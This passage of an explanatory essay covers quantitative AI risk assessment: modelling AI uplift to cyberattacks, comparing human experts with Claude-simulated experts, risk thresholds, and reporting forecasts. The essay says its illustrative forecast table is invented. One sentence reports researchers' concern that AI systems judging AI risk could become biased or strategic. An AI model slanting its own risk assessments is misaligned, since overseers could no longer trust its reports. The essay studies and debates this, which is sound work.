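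The bottom row exaggerates the uncertainty, since the nine steps are unlikely to be all at their low values or all at their high values at once. For their main results, Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every input many thousands of times and records the spread of the totals. They also checked the baseline against outside evidence. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid in 2024.

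To estimate how much AI helps, the researchers then used two benchmarks, one of 40 hacking puzzles and the other of 40 real software flaws. For the ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts considered an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimated how unrestricted access to it would change each input. Each expert had about 50 estimates to make, with ranges and reasons, and revised them after a group discussion. This took too long to repeat for every scenario, so the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts.

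The simulated experts estimated that the AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to lower expected damage in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a powerful state, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. A few very high values can pull up an average, so leaving them out lowers the expected damage even if the most likely value stays the same.

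Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, and the human experts predicted a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps of an attack, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, total damage would be 97% lower.

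The simulated estimates are also somewhat circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 set the puzzle score that represented current AI, and the same model, simulating the experts, estimated what that score meant for crime. Jackson and colleagues worry that AI systems' judgments of AI risk could become biased or even strategic as the systems become more capable.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the comparisons between risks can help set priorities. Their models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. The models also can't estimate the risk from a wholly new kind of attack, because its baseline is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero.

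In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic suggested describing an AI model in detail to experts and asking them directly whether a given attacker could use it to complete a given step, instead of using benchmarks. The modellers replied that some of their own experts had found a benchmark task irrelevant to the step they were estimating. They are adding other evidence, including incident reports and tests on realistic networks. They also agreed that losing control of AI is a very different risk from a nuclear accident, for which engineers developed many of these methods.

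Biological attacks are harder to model than cyberattacks. Experts on hacking can consult decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that no comparable record of biological attacks exists, so experts have to reason about attacks that never happened. Multiplying their estimates in the same way would therefore produce a figure that depends much more on which experts were asked.

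### Who sets the limit?

A risk estimate has more influence if someone has decided how much risk is too much. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI companies mostly set limits on a model's capabilities instead of on the level of risk.

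*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes numerical limits for AI, such as "No more than 10% chance per year" that an AI model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. It found no developer that had set such a limit. Later that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company 7% for how it defined the risk it would tolerate. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still urged Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable.

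The wording of a risk limit matters as much as the number. A 10% chance every year amounts to a 65% chance over ten years. If the limit applied separately to ten AI models with independent risks, the combined chance could reach 65% in a single year. Many developers avoid estimating total risk by considering only how much a new model adds to a baseline. If each new model raises the risk by 10% compared with the last, ten releases multiply it by 2.6, even though no single release looks alarming.

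Estimates also have to be good enough to compare with the limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, maps of linked conditional probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. Under its proposal, researchers would begin with small networks for a few critical thresholds. Developers could still choose convenient inputs, as NASA did when it assumed a low booster failure rate for its plutonium launches. An AI developer that can't release a model unless the estimated risk is under 0.1% will have a strong reason to choose inputs that keep the estimate below that limit.

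### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn wants experts to include what they don't know in their estimates. For example, someone might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief, in this technical sense, is the share of the possibilities that the evidence supports. Only one side definitely has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is the share that the evidence doesn't rule out. Two sides definitely have no star, so Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who wants a probability could estimate 1/3 from the three sides they have seen.

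An expert on AI could answer in the same way with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability without using the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

Two very different experts can then have the same p(doom).

| Expert's answer [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
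|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |

The first expert fully understands the odds, while the second knows almost nothing and gets 25% only because the little evidence available is three to one against catastrophe.

A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of belief, will object that a decision still needs one number. Suppose a government can spend $30 billion to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. Judging only by expected cost, it should pay if the probability is above 30%. The second expert's Belief of 0.1% and Plausibility of 99.7% allow a probability on either side of that threshold. Lohn's formula gives 25%, so the government should not pay, but treating the unknown part as equally likely to go either way, as in the last column, gives almost 50%, so it should. The government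 has to choose how to treat the unknown part, and a Bayesian would want it to make that choice openly.

The essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that the available evidence can't show which starting assumptions are right. A perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out its own assumptions with complete precision, but it could not create the missing data. This is a good reason to expect experts to disagree, but the government still has to make a decision.

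The extra numbers are more helpful in deciding whether to wait for more research. More research can't change the first expert's estimate, but even a modest study might change the second expert's a lot. A government that hears only "25%" from both can't tell whether waiting would be useful.

Combining several experts is harder. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If they assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Both rules assume that the experts have separate evidence, but AI experts have often read the same papers. Lohn suggests a different method for that case, and accepts that some combinations give paradoxical results. Asking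 experts how strong the evidence is on each side therefore seems more useful than the arithmetic for combining their answers.

### Writing out a 5% chance

Suppose a panel of 12 forecasters announces a 5% chance of a catastrophic AI cyberattack. Every figure in this example is invented. A fuller report could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A cyberattack on a power, water or hospital system directly causes more than 50 deaths, and AI carried out most of the steps. Three named investigators decide which cases count. |
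| Time span | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 |
| Probability | 5%, the panel's average, or about 1.7% a year |
| Larger disasters | More than 1,000 deaths: 0.5%. More than 100,000: 0.005%. |
| Conditions | 8% if an AI model with expert hacking skills and no safeguards is free to download by mid-2027, and 2% if not. The panel considers these equally likely. |
| Range | Individual answers run from 0.2% to 20%, with a median of 3.5%. |
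| Evidence | Weak. The panel had many tests on practice networks but no past attack on this scale. |
| Dissent | The forecaster at 20% expects a war in which states attack each other's hospitals. The two lowest think criminals will avoid killing people because it attracts the police. |
| Interests | Three members work for AI developers. Without them, the average is 6%. |
| What would change it | The panel will meet within 30 days if an AI system completes a specified attack on a defended test network, or if investigators confirm a first death. |

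Officials can do more with this breakdown than with the 5% alone. If a policy cut the chance of the unsafeguarded release from 50% to 20% and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 5% to 3.2%. Officials can also see that a third of the average comes from the one forecaster who said 20%, and consider whether to plan for that person's war scenario.

Officials could also use the range to test policies, by checking each proposal at both 0.2% and 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and a reader replied on AI Snake Oil that policies should also help if the risk is high.

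### Would the caveats survive?

Most people would never see the table. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes an investment strategist who told the television channel CNBC that there was a 50/50 chance that AI would destroy humanity by mid-century. The average viewer would probably not realise that this was only one person's degree of belief. Television coverage of the panel's 5% would likewise leave out the range, the dissent and the weak evidence behind it.

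The panel can limit the damage by writing the summary itself and putting the event and deadline in the same sentence as the number, as in "a 5% chance that an AI-run cyberattack kills more than 50 people by the end of 2029". A journalist who shortens that will probably still mention the deaths. Using words instead of a number would not solve the problem, since the planners meant 30% but President Kennedy received only the phrase "a fair chance".

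The authors' interests are harder to deal with. In the example, the three employees of AI developers gave an average estimate of 2%, compared with 6% for everyone else. The employees may be playing down a risk that could hurt their companies, or they may know about safeguards that outsiders haven't seen. Disclosing their jobs lets readers notice the gap but doesn't explain it. People outside the companies can have interests too, if their funding or reputation depends on the danger being large or small.

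Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Some wanted developers to build the first risk model and outsiders to challenge it with independent information. Outsiders could do this only if they saw enough of the evidence, so participants also suggested giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public gets, and legally protecting developers that report risks early.

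The last objection is that AI changes too fast for anyone to score the forecasts. The "current" AI in the cyberattack study is already more than a year old, and by the end of 2029 the panel's assumptions about hacking skills may look as dated. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement that forecasts should be updated when new evidence appears, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule.

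Frequent updates could make forecasters less accountable if each new figure replaced the old one. The US Geological Survey archives every aftershock forecast it publishes, and the panel could do the same. If it cut its estimate from 5% to 1% in 2028, both figures would stay on record, and a scorer could judge each for the period it was in force. The panel could also forecast events that will be settled within months, such as whether an AI system will complete the test attack by June. Scores on those forecasts would help readers judge whether the panel's members understand how quickly hacking skills are improving. They would be much less useful for judging whether 5% was right. Three years without a deadly attack would barely help either, because that outcome would be 95% likely if the risk were 5% and 99% likely if it were 1%.
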